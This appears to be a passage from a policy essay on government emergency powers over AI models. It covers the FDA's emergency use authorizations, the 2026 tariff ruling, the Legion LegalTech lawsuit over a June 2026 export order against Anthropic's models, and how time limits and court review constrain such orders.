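The COVID-19 public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but the FDA's emergency use authorizations (EUAs) continued because they come from a different law. A public health emergency ends after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. EUAs depend on the secretary's separate declaration under section 564, which has no expiry date. Two months before the public health emergency ended, the health department amended the finding behind that declaration so that a significant potential for an emergency would be enough to support it.

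A declaration under Section 564 used to expire after a year unless the secretary renewed it, but Congress removed that rule in 2013.

There was a good case for letting the authorizations continue. COVID-19 still killed tens of thousands of Americans in 2023. Most home tests had only an EUA, as did the vaccines for the youngest children, and an automatic cut-off would have taken them away on a date unrelated to how well they worked. The FDA promised manufacturers 180 days' notice before the device declarations ended, so they could apply for ordinary clearance. The first home antigen test got that clearance in November 2023, while many competing tests still had only EUAs.

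Without a fixed end date, however, whoever holds the office decides when an authorization ends. In August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines, which left Pfizer's vaccine without authorization for children under five. Congress had no vote on whether to continue or end them. Courts have little role either, because under section 564 these decisions are "committed to agency discretion", a phrase that usually keeps judges from reviewing them. A fast-track AI law copied from section 564 would limit court review in the same way unless its drafters removed that phrase.

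### Emergency powers in other countries

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether these provisions help. They scored constitutions on how easily leaders can declare an emergency and how much power they gain by doing so, then compared the scores with deaths in natural disasters and with human rights records.

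Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, in disasters of a given severity, more people died where the constitution gave leaders greater emergency powers. If the extra power helped governments respond, fewer people should have died. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

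The finding is a correlation, and countries with weak institutions may both grant broad powers and handle disasters badly. The American emergency powers described above also come from ordinary statutes, which Congress can amend more easily than a constitution. Still, the result casts doubt on whether more emergency power means a better response.

Preparation may also affect how often governments declare emergencies. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues examined 180 countries in the first half of 2020. They found that democracies poorly prepared for a pandemic were considerably more likely to declare a state of emergency than well-prepared democracies or dictatorships. This fits the sceptics' argument that a government with testers and plans in place would need fewer exceptions for AI.

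### The February 2026 tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court limited the president's emergency powers in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but doesn't mention tariffs. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports doesn't include the power to tax them.

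Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions this important. He thought Congress wouldn't have used vague words to hand over so much of its taxing power, and no earlier president had read IEEPA as granting that power.

An AI company would likewise want to argue that officials shouldn't be able to use an export law to switch off a general-purpose AI model if Congress has never clearly given them that power. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose files anyone can download.

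But the tariff ruling offers only limited support. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which Rasser calls central to the decision. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs, and the government would certainly describe an order about foreign users of an AI model as foreign affairs.

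The Court also didn't decide whether trade deficits were a real emergency. Judges are generally more comfortable deciding what a statute allows than whether a president has correctly judged a danger. In an AI case, that reluctance would leave the most disputed question, how dangerous the model is, largely to officials.

A trade court found the tariffs unlawful in May 2025, but they stayed in force during the long appeals, and importers paid well over $100 billion in total before the Supreme Court ruled. The same day, Trump announced a new tariff under a different law, which limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it.

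### The Legion lawsuit

The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline led to a similar challenge. Anthropic negotiated with the government, and one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The California company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was integral to its platform. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

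Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it couldn't later regain the ground it was losing to competitors. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block it in the meantime.

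Legion's broadest argument was that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It may have framed the case this way because Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision. A company challenging an export order generally has to show that the order violated the Constitution or went clearly beyond the agency's powers, not just that it was unreasonable.

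Legion made three main claims:

- Using a model on Anthropic's servers isn't an export, so the Export Control Reform Act doesn't cover it.
- IEEPA can't support the order either, because an exception called the Berman Amendment protects "informational materials".
- Under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have had to authorize such a power clearly.

The first claim looks strong, since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as outside its export rules.

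The second claim rests on the Berman Amendment, which Congress wrote to stop presidents from using economic sanctions to block books, films and other information. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a model's answers are arguably information too. But Lutnick's letter cited export law, which has no such limit, so the claim would have mattered only if the government had fallen back on IEEPA.

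The government might have had a reason to use IEEPA. As Harvard Law Review points out, American sanctions on Russia under that law already cover some cloud services, so it could fit a hosted AI model better than export law does. The government would then have had to choose between export law, which may not cover the use of a model, and sanctions law, which may protect what the model writes. The essay also mentions a third option, adding the models to the list of controlled technologies. But the category for AI model files came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025.

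The judge never ruled on any of this. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30 and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they make an exception for government actions that end too soon for courts to review and are likely to affect the same party again. Legion might have tried to use that exception, since Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but it had its software back and no obvious business reason to keep paying for a lawsuit.

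Officials can avoid an unfavourable ruling by withdrawing the order being challenged. That helps the person who sued, but the next company has to bring its own case. Mark and Scher describe how Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule in the 1990s that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed that the rule restricted his speech, but the government later loosened its regulations and the case ended without a binding precedent.

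### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. The resulting rulings conflict. Neither law is strictly an emergency law, but the cases show how judges treat urgent security claims about AI.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in late August. She found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

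The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon, with one of the three judges dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November.

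The Washington ruling supports the argument that courts defer on national security. It also matters more than the California ruling for a future emergency power, because section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would send challenges to the federal district court in Washington, whose decisions go to this appeals court. But the California ruling shows that a judge who looks at the evidence may find that the stated danger wasn't the government's real reason for acting.

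### The senators' letter

Congress can also question executive officials. On August 3, five senators wrote to the Commerce, State and Treasury secretaries, the White House chief of staff and other officials about what they called an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". Spencer Fane calls the letter bipartisan, but the five signers it names, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, are all Democrats.

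They asked what standard determines whether a model is risky enough to restrict, which laws the administration plans to use, and which agencies decide. They also asked how a company can challenge a restriction and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, by early September.

The questions appear to have received no public answer. The administration's framework for reviewing frontier models might have answered several of them, but Conner noted that it was still secret in mid-October. In September a nonprofit watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

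A letter from senators has no legal force, and the party in the minority can't normally issue subpoenas. Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government doesn't publish "is informed" letters, which it has usually sent to chip exporters about particular buyers. That privacy makes some sense when the letter concerns one suspicious customer in China, but much less when it takes a product away from everyone.

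### How long each power lasts

The table compares five emergency powers discussed so far. The last is only a bill.

| Power | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| EUA | No fixed limit | Health secretary, through the FDA |
| Defense Production Act (DPA) priority order | Until the supplier fills it or the agency cancels it | The agency that placed it, or a court |
| Export-control letter | Until further notice | Commerce Department, or a court on narrow grounds |
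| EU derogation under Article 46 | A limited period with no stated maximum | National regulator, which must withdraw it if the European Commission finds it unjustified |
| FRONTIER Act order | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Commerce Secretary, or a court once the order is final |

Congress could also end any of the American powers by passing a law, but it would usually have to overcome a veto.

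The length of a time limit seems to matter less than who has to act to extend it. National emergencies have a one-year limit, but they can last for decades because the president who uses the power also renews it. In August 2025 Trump took control of Washington's police under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress didn't, and federal control expired on September 10. The city then dropped its lawsuit over the attorney general's order naming an emergency police commissioner, which she had already rescinded (Bloomberg Law, *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police*, 2025). The limit didn't apply to National Guard troops, who stayed in the city under separate authority.

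Congress has renewed the DPA more than 50 times since 1950, which supports the view that renewals become routine. But Bullock and colleagues note that four of the act's original seven titles have lapsed. Those included the Korean War powers to control wages and prices, which might well have survived if the president alone had decided whether to renew them.

### Would limits have worked on the June order?

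Supporters of an emergency power to stop AI models expect deadlines, written findings and court review to prevent abuse. The June order ended after 18 days, too soon for section 8's deadline or court review to matter. A written finding would have helped more, because outside experts had little to check except the company's account.

But written reasons don't stop a determined official. Trump's tariff orders explained at length why trade deficits were an emergency. Reasons are most useful when someone independent can test them, as Judge Lin did in California. But a judge who defers to the government on security may accept a weak explanation as readily as a good one.

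Court review also requires someone willing to sue. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may prefer to settle, as Anthropic did in June. Section 8 would give the hearing to the developer, so a customer like Legion could lose its business while the developer and the government negotiated. Letting seriously affected customers submit evidence would be a modest improvement and would show officials who would suffer if they kept the model offline.

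Section 8's weakest limit is the renewal of final orders. The Commerce Secretary would have to make a new finding each time, which is more than a president must do to renew a national emergency, but the Secretary would be deciding whether to continue an order he or she had issued. Congress could require its own vote after the first renewal, as with Washington's police, but a deadlock could put a dangerous model back online. Requiring a judge's approval would be safer, provided the developer could respond to the government's evidence.

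Temporary permission to use an AI tool raises the opposite problem. If permission for the hospital repair agent expired before anyone had finished the ordinary review, hospitals would lose a tool that might be working well. That is a reason to give advance notice and allow a short transition, as the FDA planned for tests, but the permission should still end if the company hasn't produced the evidence it promised. When a stop order expires too soon, users get back a model that may be dangerous, so the case for extending the order while a judge decides is stronger.
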